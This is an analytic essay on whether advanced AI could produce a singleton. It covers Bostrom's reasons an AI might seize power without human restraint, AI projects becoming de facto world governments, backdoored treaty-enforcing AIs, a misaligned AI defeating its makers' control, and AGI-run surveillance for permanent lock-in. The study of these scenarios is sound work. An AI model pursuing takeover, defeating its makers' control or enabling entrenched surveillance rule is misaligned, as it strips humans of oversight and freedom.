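Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected most of the rest would have a vast material advantage even if everyone else later had equally good machines. If countries took resources in proportion to their output, one with 90 per cent of the world economy would take 90 per cent of the solar system. Its share wouldn't rise, but keeping that share would no longer depend on having better technology. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 per cent of world output might end up with 99 per cent of the resources. Davidson leaves open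 whether the first to arrive could take that much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares expansion into space with that of Russia, which increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Modern Russia still benefits from that land. In space, a latecomer would also have to lift its equipment out of the Earth's gravity while the first arrival was already building with local materials. But other countries would see the expansion coming, and clear international rules against exclusive claims would make them more likely to intervene while they still could. The leader would also have to control its own settlers.

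### Why a winner might hold back

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been able to get one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike, but the United States did neither. Its advantage may have been smaller than this suggests. A commenter on Grace's post argued that a few atomic bombs would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942.

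Bostrom gives several reasons why human governments hold back from attempting a takeover and why an AI might not. Governments usually gain less from each addition to their territory, so few would risk everything they have for a small chance of ten times as much. An AI might value the hundredth planet as highly as the first. People also follow moral rules, stick to established roles and settle for outcomes that are good enough, but an AI would not necessarily do the same. Finally, people know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries, while a superintelligence might predict the result of a takeover well enough to lose this reason for caution.

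Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then turn on the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Anyone who expects this has a reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom thinks a single unified AI would not have this problem. Davidson raises the same problem for a trading bloc, since half its members could later outgrow the other half, but thinks a shared ideology might hold it together. A single country could use its government to stop such a split.

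The last reason is that world conquest in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people. A power that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone would be much more tempted to take control, whether it was a human government or an AI.

These reasons make an AI more likely to take over than a government in the same position, but they don't make a takeover certain. The arguments about territory and moral rules depend on the AI's goals. Bostrom shows only that an AI could lack human restraint, and its designers might succeed in giving it that restraint.

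An AI project might also become the highest authority without anyone planning a conquest. *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished work by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar published by Forethought, describes how this could happen. Someone has to decide whose instructions the first AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the board controls AI systems that could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still give power away, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own decision. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim this will happen. It depends on how fast and how far AI improves itself, and on whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

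MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment until they got access to the models. An international consortium would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer adversaries, which makes it one of the most likely routes to a single dominant agency. They nevertheless favour a consortium of democracies, with fixed voting shares and a temporary constitution, as the safest arrangement, because several governments could stop one another from turning it into an autocracy.

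*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two routes to global government. In one, a country or coalition becomes much more powerful than the rest of the world combined and so governs it in practice. In the other, the major powers agree on stronger global institutions to manage rapid technological change and avoid races.

### What rivals could do about it

Davidson deliberately leaves war out of his analysis. That is a large omission, because a country that has fallen far behind economically can still have nuclear weapons. A leader with 64 times its rival's industrial output could still lose its major cities. To have a decisive advantage, it would need a way to disable the rival's weapons or intercept nearly all of them. Superintelligent engineers might find one. Until they did, the leader could dominate the world economy but still be unable to give orders to another nuclear power.

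If one state developed truly effective missile defence, it could strike first without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might attack while its own missiles could still get through. Similarly, a more convincing case that superintelligence brings supremacy would give a rival more reason to act before anyone builds it.

A rival could sabotage the data centres, chip supplies or software that the leading project depends on without starting a full-scale war. If it credibly threatened to do this whenever a project neared supremacy, the leader might slow down or agree to share control. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the prospect of an AI project becoming a world government could lead excluded countries to steal models, cut corners on safety or bomb facilities. They therefore want outsiders to receive large benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

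Deterrence by sabotage works only if the rival notices in time that a project is close to success and can do it lasting damage. Both sides must also expect the leader not to respond with nuclear weapons. A takeoff lasting several years might leave enough time for deterrence to work. Bostrom points out that a takeoff lasting days could be over before anyone outside the project noticed. The leader could also sabotage its competitors to keep them from catching up.

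Weaker powers might instead combine against the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the objection that other projects will be only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner and that coalitions will make up the difference. One reply is that such coalitions are hard to form. Today, the second- to tenth-strongest states could unite against the strongest, but they usually don't. Two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength may be more realistic. That would still be a multipolar world, so the reply weakens the objection without showing that one side would win.

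### How large the leads are now

Recent leads in AI have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These stays are for individual models, so a company can end its own model's stay by releasing a better one.

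Open-weight models give some idea of how fast capabilities spread, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run them. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026) that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months, or 7 points.

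The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the newsletter Interconnects, standard tests also run models in simple set-ups rather than in the software their developers trained them to use.

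If power doubled every two years, a four-month lead would make the leader 12 per cent more powerful than its follower, and a seven-week lead about 5 per cent. If power doubled every month, the same leads would make it 16 times and about 3 times as powerful. Today's short leads are therefore good evidence that no developer has a decisive advantage now, but much weaker evidence that none would have one during a period of faster growth. The leads could also change. A leader that stopped selling access to its best models would be harder to copy, and published parameters are of little use to a country without enough chips to run them.

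The index has risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, so it doesn't yet show progress speeding up. But its points measure test performance, and nobody knows how many would amount to a doubling of economic or military power. It is also hard to predict who would benefit if progress did speed up, because the lead changes often and the developer in front at the start might have been second a few weeks earlier.

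## How technology could make global agreement and enforcement easier

A singleton could also form by agreement, without any one actor pulling ahead of the rest. The major powers might set up a common authority if they feared the results of rivalry enough and could check on one another well enough. Technology can make a failure to coordinate more destructive, and it can make promises easier to monitor and enforce. States that want an agreement because weapons have become more destructive still need a way to trust it.

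### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

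His main example is a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear weapon. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In that world, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted other physicists to keep quiet about it, but he could not have explained why without spreading the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would only have delayed the rediscovery of the method. Once it was public, some people would have used it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

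The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

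He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it | Policing that stops individuals before they act |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack | Global governance that can disarm states |
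| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global governance that makes every state regulate them |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Even well-coordinated actors misjudge the risk | More caution |

Bostrom considers responses that would not require stronger government. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones could buy time.

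The other approach is to change people's motives. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people would have to use a new weapon to devastate civilisation. It might take anywhere from one to a million. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed falls within a band 0.3 powers of ten wide, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. That band is 5 per cent of a range of six powers of ten, and 10 per cent of a range of three.

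This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme policing system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others, and domestic policing would not stop states from attacking one another. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities would require global governance as well.

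He also doubts that the world could wait until a black ball appeared. A dangerous discovery might allow only days of warning, while international negotiations can take decades. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament.

The Cold War is also evidence against expecting a singleton to form simply because the world needs one. The hypothesis concerns what civilisation would need to survive, which it might not get. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The governance he has in mind would have to prevent disasters such as great-power wars, but it need not make states cooperate on much else. Even so, an authority that could disarm any state against its will would come close to being a singleton. It would not have to arise by agreement,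 since a dominant superpower could serve the same purpose.

### Is the urn a good model?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn is too crude a model of invention. Because technologies depend on earlier ones, researchers could map them in advance, like the technology trees in video games. They could then identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a refutation.

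Bostrom partly allows for this when he discusses slowing dangerous research. He suggests giving the balls different textures, as clues to their colour, and tying some together with string. A good map would make it easier to slow the right research. But someone would still have to stop people from pursuing the dangerous branches, and the apocalyptic residual could use a detailed map to find them. Szilard would have faced the same problem with a map as with his own discovery.

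Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, worldwide surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. But a fictional character is weak evidence of the effect's size. Bostrom's calculation also limits its importance, because if halving the residual reduces the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only slightly. Bostrom himself raises a stronger objection to surveillance, which is that it could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion.

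Readers disagree about how much surveillance Bostrom thinks is necessary. He writes that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 technologies would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, understates this by saying Bostrom claims only that surveillance would be necessary against a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. But Bostrom makes no overall judgement about whether the world should build such a system, and he accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford adequate protection. Against some pathogens, vaccines or protective equipment might be enough.

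### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. Assadi uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why they sometimes can't. The two obstacles that matter here are private information and the inability to make binding promises.

Suppose that powers A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. On average, A would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and B would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer peace if A gets any share between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c_A and c_B, A's share must lie between

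p − c_A and p + c_B.

Private information can eliminate this range. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.75, it will demand at least 0.65. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, it will concede at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both. They can agree only if A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by no more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

States could close the gap by showing each other their forces, but a state may weaken itself by doing so. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to destroy the weapons it would use. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help.

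Lie detection would reveal a different kind of private information: whether a leader is willing to fight. Any leader can claim to be, so a rival has little reason to believe it. A reliable lie detector would let the leader prove it. Current methods are not reliable, and technology might also produce better ways to deceive.

Neither method would make promises binding. A lie detector could show that A's leader intends to keep an agreement, but the leader might later change their mind or lose office. Suppose A and B agree to divide the territory 60 to 40, and A's share makes it so much stronger that its chance of winning a later war rises to 0.85. B would then get only 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 by fighting, so A could force B to accept little more than that. If B foresees this and would gain little from its share in the meantime, it will fight now for 0.3. Both would be better off if A could bind itself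 to the agreement, because A would get 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.3.

One solution is for countries to put large sums in escrow when they sign a treaty, and to lose the money if they break it. Jon Hovi and collaborators have proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks it could also work for peace treaties. In the example, A could gain up to 0.35 by breaking the agreement, so it would have to deposit more than half the value of its share of the territory. The deposit would also have to be somewhere A could not seize it, even after A had become much stronger.

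### A jointly built enforcer

Assadi also discusses a proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement automatically. A and B might build an AI system with enough weapons to defeat whichever of them crossed the new border first. They would have to finish it before dividing the territory, because otherwise A could use its new strength to stop the project.

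B still has to worry that A has built in a back door. Let s be the probability B assigns to this, and suppose that a back door would leave B with only 0.05. B should accept the enforcer if

0.4(1 − s) + 0.05s ≥ 0.3,

which means that s must be no more than about 29 per cent. If A faces the same danger from B, it needs s to be no more than about 18 per cent, because it would do better than B in a war. The requirement is much stricter if a back door would let A use the enforcer to conquer B completely. If B considers that outcome as bad as −1, it can accept a risk of only about 7 per cent. So the more powerful the enforcer is, the more certain both sides must be that nobody has tampered with it.

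Such certainty is hard to get even for simple software. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks harmless to experts but secretly misbehaves. In its 2015 nuclear disarmament scenario, two states had agreed to check whether objects were real warheads by comparing them with a trusted sample. A program would output only yes or no, to keep the weapons' design secret. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A programming language that allowed mathematical proofs about the code might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could still have misunderstood what they had proved.

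Neural networks would be harder to inspect. Some writers expect AGIs to coordinate easily by showing one another their code, but Assadi points out that AGIs resembling today's systems may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more hopeful. They think developers could test AI systems in a great many simulated situations and perhaps design them so that supervisors could read their thoughts. This would help A and B, especially if each could run its own tests. But the tests would miss a back door triggered only by a secret signal unless they included that signal.

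A and B must also decide who can switch the enforcer off. If A can do it alone, the agreement will last only until A is strong enough to want to break it. If both must consent, a power that benefits from a malfunction can block repairs. If nobody can switch it off, neither side can escape the agreement, even to correct a mistake in it.

In the last case, if the two powers were the only major powers in the world, an enforcer that could defend itself against both would be the highest authority on any matter they had given it to decide. If those matters included the major features of their domains, such as territory, the enforcer would be a singleton in the strict sense. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that a similar, AGI-based institution would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. The paper takes no position on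 whether states would do so.

### How AGI could remove limits on size

Unity could also come about through the growth of organisations. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing mainly because people are hard to coordinate. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more output, and merged monopolies can supply one another at cost instead of adding a mark-up at each stage. But workers have their own goals, so companies must monitor them, and some information never reaches the people who need it. The costs of monitoring and missing information grow faster than the number of workers.

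As a simple illustration, suppose that each of n workers adds b to a company's output and that coordinating them costs cn² in total. The company's net output is then

bn − cn²,

which is highest when n = b/2c. If c falls by 90 per cent, the best size becomes ten times as large. If c falls to zero, there is no best size and the company should keep growing.

Dai thinks a company whose workers were all AGIs loyal to its chief executive would eliminate almost all the costs that come from differing goals. On grounds of efficiency alone, he sees no reason copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. A country might therefore nationalise its productive resources, put them under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

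However, copies with the same goals would still have to exchange information, and they might all make the same mistake. Also, if several countries had similar AGIs, each could reorganise itself in this way and the world would remain multipolar. Two such countries could gain more by merging, but first they would have to agree on whose goals the combined AGI would serve, which is the same bargaining problem that A and B faced over their territory.

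### Escaping competition without a singleton

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives three alternative ways to prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage. Only a world government is clearly a singleton.

He cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of coordination without a central authority. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers did all the monitoring and enforcement themselves. On a global scale, states have limited the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Alanya's system depended on boats in the wrong place being easy to see. Secret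 weapons laboratories are hard to detect, so multilateral coordination on weapons would need much better verification.

Coordination would also be easier if people wanted more similar things. Assadi suggests that greater wealth might reduce conflict, because the more people have, the less they value further gains. Moral views might also converge, though he presents this only as a possibility.

As an example of defensive advantage, he mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

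Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the three conditions holds. Its probability is then at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

He gives no estimates. With the purely illustrative values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.336:

| What happens first in Assadi's sequence | Calculation | Probability |
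|---|---|---|
| A world government forms | 0.4 | 40% |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Neither, but a strong defensive advantage | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 8.4% |
| None of the three | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 33.6% |

The result is a lower bound because a world government might form but fail to control competition, or collapse too early to matter. It leaves out extinction, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would die out first would lower the bound to about 27 per cent.

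To get the bound below 1 per cent, someone who gave all three conditions the same chance would have to be more than 78 per cent confident that each would be met, even assuming the earlier ones had failed. Such confidence is hard to justify because the failures are probably related. If no world government forms because states can't verify one another's promises, strong coordination is also less likely.

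In the illustration, humanity has a 26 per cent chance of avoiding an evolutionary future without a world government. Some of the outcomes in that 26 per cent might still count as singletons. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and a worldwide confederation of the same kind would be just as hard to classify.

### Technologies that pull the other way

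Cryptography, which Bostrom counts against the singleton hypothesis, would matter more as more of life and the economy moved online. In his later paper, Bostrom argues that the authorities would not need to break any codes if cameras recorded everything people typed and had on their screens. This would work for people, but AI programs that exchange encrypted messages have no keyboards or screens to film, so the authorities would have to inspect or control the computers they run on.

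Cryptography also helps states reach agreements, through zero-knowledge proofs and some kinds of escrow. It may therefore favour agreements among independent powers over an authority that watches everyone.

Cheap defence would reduce both the need for a common authority and its ability to enforce decisions. A country that nobody could successfully attack would have less reason to seek other countries' protection and could ignore their orders. Assadi points out that North Korea has only about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can bombard Seoul with artillery. Other countries might be unable to enforce a treaty against such a state even if they all supported it.

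Weapons that small groups can use strengthen Bostrom's case for policing and might persuade frightened governments to accept it. But people who opposed a common authority could use these weapons too, and the authority would be most vulnerable while it was still being set up. If the weapons spread before states could detect them, governments might lose control of their own territories before they could agree on how to govern the world.

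## Why artificial intelligence might make a singleton last

Suppose that a world authority has formed and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking up in each century. By historical standards it would be exceptionally secure. A million years is ten thousand centuries, so its chance of lasting that long is

0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10^(−44).

A singleton would have to cut its risk of breaking up to about 1 in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The risk need not start that low if it keeps falling. A singleton that starts with a 1 per cent risk in its first century and halves it every century has about a 98 per cent chance of never breaking up, because all its future risks add up to about 2 per cent.

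AI could make it harder for a singleton to last. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, wars and shifts of power might come much faster once machines do the thinking. If history ran a thousand times faster, an authority with a 1 per cent risk of falling in each century's worth of events would have about 4 chances in 100,000 of surviving one calendar century.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman nevertheless argue that AGI would make it possible to push the risk low enough. Their argument starts from an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it concerns how a dominant agency could become a lasting singleton. They defend three premises:

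1. The institution can store a detailed specification of its values without losing any of it.
2. It can build AGI systems that carry out those values and go on doing so.
3. Given its dominance, it can prevent natural disasters and other actors on Earth from disrupting it.

### Storing values without loss

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but they didn't write down enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. If engineers learn to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, an institution could preserve its founders' minds this way. Otherwise, it could preserve an AGI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving the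 question to the Supreme Court.

The stored mind is a very long string of digits, and random faults will change some of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. A majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has probability

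3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. A majority of five fails about once in 100,000. Each further pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times less likely.

The institution also has to repair the copies before errors accumulate. Suppose it compares them once a year and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of an error every year, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 300 times in a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of one or more wrong results in that time is less than 1 in 2,000. Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and modern error-correcting codes need much less extra storage than plain copying.

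The same method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common result becomes the input for the next. The number of machines needed per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only about doubles the number of machines needed for each one.

This depends on the errors being independent. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys every copy inside. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore propose keeping the data, AI systems and equipment needed for rebuilding in many distant places, and replacing whatever an earthquake or fire destroys. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy everything at once.

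Adding copies doesn't protect against an event that affects all of them. If such an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it would happen about a hundred times in a million years, whether there were eleven copies or eleven thousand. Every copy would also share any mistake in the original specification, and error correction would preserve it.

Natural disasters are probably a small part of this shared risk. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a natural disaster causing human extinction or a permanent collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An institution run by AI should do better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust could block sunlight for years and kill the plants that people and animals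 eat. Machines with nuclear power or large energy reserves could wait for the dust to settle. Biological pandemics would not affect them, and error correction would suppress the random copying mistakes from which a computer virus might evolve.

### Keeping AI systems loyal

Error correction makes sure that a computer runs its program correctly, but it can't stop the program from reaching a new conclusion about what is worth doing. An AGI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and some of what it learns might change its values if they are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be.

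The second premise therefore requires alignment that lasts. Finnveden and his co-authors call an AGI aligned with an institution's goal if it pursues that goal competently and fails only by accident, never by working against it. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably. They think the problem is probably solvable with enough time and effort, because a dominant institution faces an easier version of it than today's AI developers do:

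- The institution needs AI of only about human ability, which should be easier to control than superintelligence.
- It can forbid everyone else to use unaligned AI. Its own systems can then be slow and expensive, and it can spend years studying how each one works.
- The system's values need only be close to those of its makers. A system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could disagree with them about borderline cases and still stop every flagrant violation.

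To deal with later changes, the institution could reset its systems often and have unchanged copies supervise the ones that had learned more. It could also forbid its systems to study ideas that seemed to unsettle their goals. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology, so that its systems rarely faced situations their makers had not considered.

If alignment fails, the three authors expect AI systems with other goals to end up ruling the world. They don't discuss whether such a world could be stable. This gap is important for the singleton hypothesis because a misaligned AI that took over could itself be a singleton. Even after defeating its makers' attempts to control it, it would need its own way to keep its copies and successors loyal.

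### Preventing disruption

Outsiders have ended or changed many regimes. Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and fell after twelve years. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An institution that ruled the whole Earth would face no foreign armies, at least until it met an alien civilisation.

The remaining threat to the institution would be its own population. If aligned AGI systems ran the army, the power stations and the administration, the institution could survive without human supporters. People could then harm it only through actively dangerous acts, which it could watch for.

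The most thorough method that *AGI and Lock-in* costs is to assign an AGI to watch every person all the time. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, round-the-clock surveillance would cost about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. For eight billion people, the costs are roughly as follows:

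| Fall in price since 2022 | Cost per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88,000 | $700 trillion |
| 6-fold (one slow decade) | $15,000 | $117 trillion |
| 36-fold (two slow decades) | $2,400 | $19 trillion |
| 300-fold (one fast decade) | $290 | $2.3 trillion |

World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so the world could not have afforded such surveillance at 2022 prices. It would still be ruinously expensive after a decade of slowly falling prices, but after a decade of rapidly falling prices it would cost about 2 per cent of world output. The three authors expect AGI to make computers cheaper and the world much richer, and so conclude that even this much surveillance would use only a small fraction of the economy.

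A less intrusive system might be enough. The institution mainly has to stop people from acquiring weapons they could use to destroy or defy it, and from founding independent settlements in space. It might not need to censor anyone, since its AI systems would stay loyal whatever the public believed. It could also let people change its policies by voting while making a violent overthrow impossible.

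MacAskill describes how rulers could prevent rebellion without surveillance. After AGI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds wanted, so rulers could design a population to support them. This wouldn't work on people already alive when the rulers took power, unless the rulers could also change what those people wanted.

AI systems would be harder to monitor than people, because an AGI of human ability might not understand what a more capable AI was planning. The institution would therefore have to own the most advanced AI or ban any AI better than its own. Finnveden and his co-authors are also unsure about cybersecurity. An attack that would do only local damage in a more divided world might do wider damage in a world with one centre of power. If every government office and robot ran the same software, one flaw could disable them all at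 once, however many copies there were.

### How sure the authors are

*AGI and Lock-in* gives separate judgements for the parts of the argument and for different lengths of time:

| Claim | The authors' confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could store its values without loss | Seems solid |
| A dominant institution could prevent disruption | Seems solid |
| AGI systems could be aligned and stay aligned | Somewhat less certain |
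| A civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A society could stay stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, apart from the danger of aliens |

On alignment, they know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every way values might change. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal causes of change. They regard 20 per cent as a fairly robust minimum for the probability that it could do so for a trillion years.

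They are confident about the first few million years largely because an institution could choose to stagnate. If it gave up economic growth and new technology, it would seldom have to apply its values to anything new. But if it stopped too early, it might not develop the means to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. An institution that kept growing and learning would have to rely more heavily on alignment, the least certain part of the argument.

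All these judgements are about what would be possible. The paper acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals its founders could never change. It doesn't estimate the probability that an actual singleton would last a million years, which would also depend on the chances that someone became dominant, solved alignment and wanted permanence.

### Lock-in escape velocity

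An institution would not need all this technology when it was founded. It could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to develop better methods. Its leaders also would not have to decide at the start which values to make permanent.

MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can initially make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find a way to secure the next 20, and during those 20, the next 40. Rulers who could never have planned to stay in power for a million years might do so by repeatedly extending their rule.

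The arithmetic depends on what "very likely" means. Suppose the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods cover more than a million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is

0.9^17 ≈ 0.17.

If each period stayed a decade long, with a 90 per cent chance of survival, the chance of surviving a million years would be less than 1 in 10^4,500. Lengthening the periods raises that chance enormously, but the chance of survival still falls toward zero as more periods pass. To have a lasting chance of ruling forever, the leaders must also keep reducing the risk in each new period. If they halve it each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, their chance of ruling forever is about 81 per cent.

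A group might at first entrench only its own position, and later make particular laws permanent too. MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. Because he expects AGI soon, he thinks someone could reach escape velocity today.

He gives several reasons to expect rulers to try. Surveillance that protects the public from home-made biological weapons would also protect the government from its opponents. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have a selfish interest in the very distant future. People who sincerely want to prevent a fascist or communist takeover may think it reckless to leave the future open. He also points to past purges, such as the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The crusade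 is good evidence that those in power try to eliminate rival beliefs, but not that they can do so permanently, because the Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism three centuries later.

People could use the same process to keep the future open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the leading country might pause advanced AI development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders saw they needed more time. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track for an outcome close to the best possible.) Or, once aligned AGI existed, the leading country might invite all countries to a one-month constitutional convention, which could adopt a constitution for a year and then renegotiate it.

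A commenter on that post objected that rulers who entrench themselves want power in every period, while people who pause to reflect may change their minds about whether to continue. Each pause therefore won't necessarily lead to a longer one. The commenter added that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself become a gradual lock-in.

### How much might be settled this century

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. On this estimate, most of the uncertainty about how well things will go would remain in 2100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, would fall by only about 18%.

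He offers the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model. It rests partly on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time gave AGI, on one definition of the term, a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also expects that if AI causes explosive growth, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all others.

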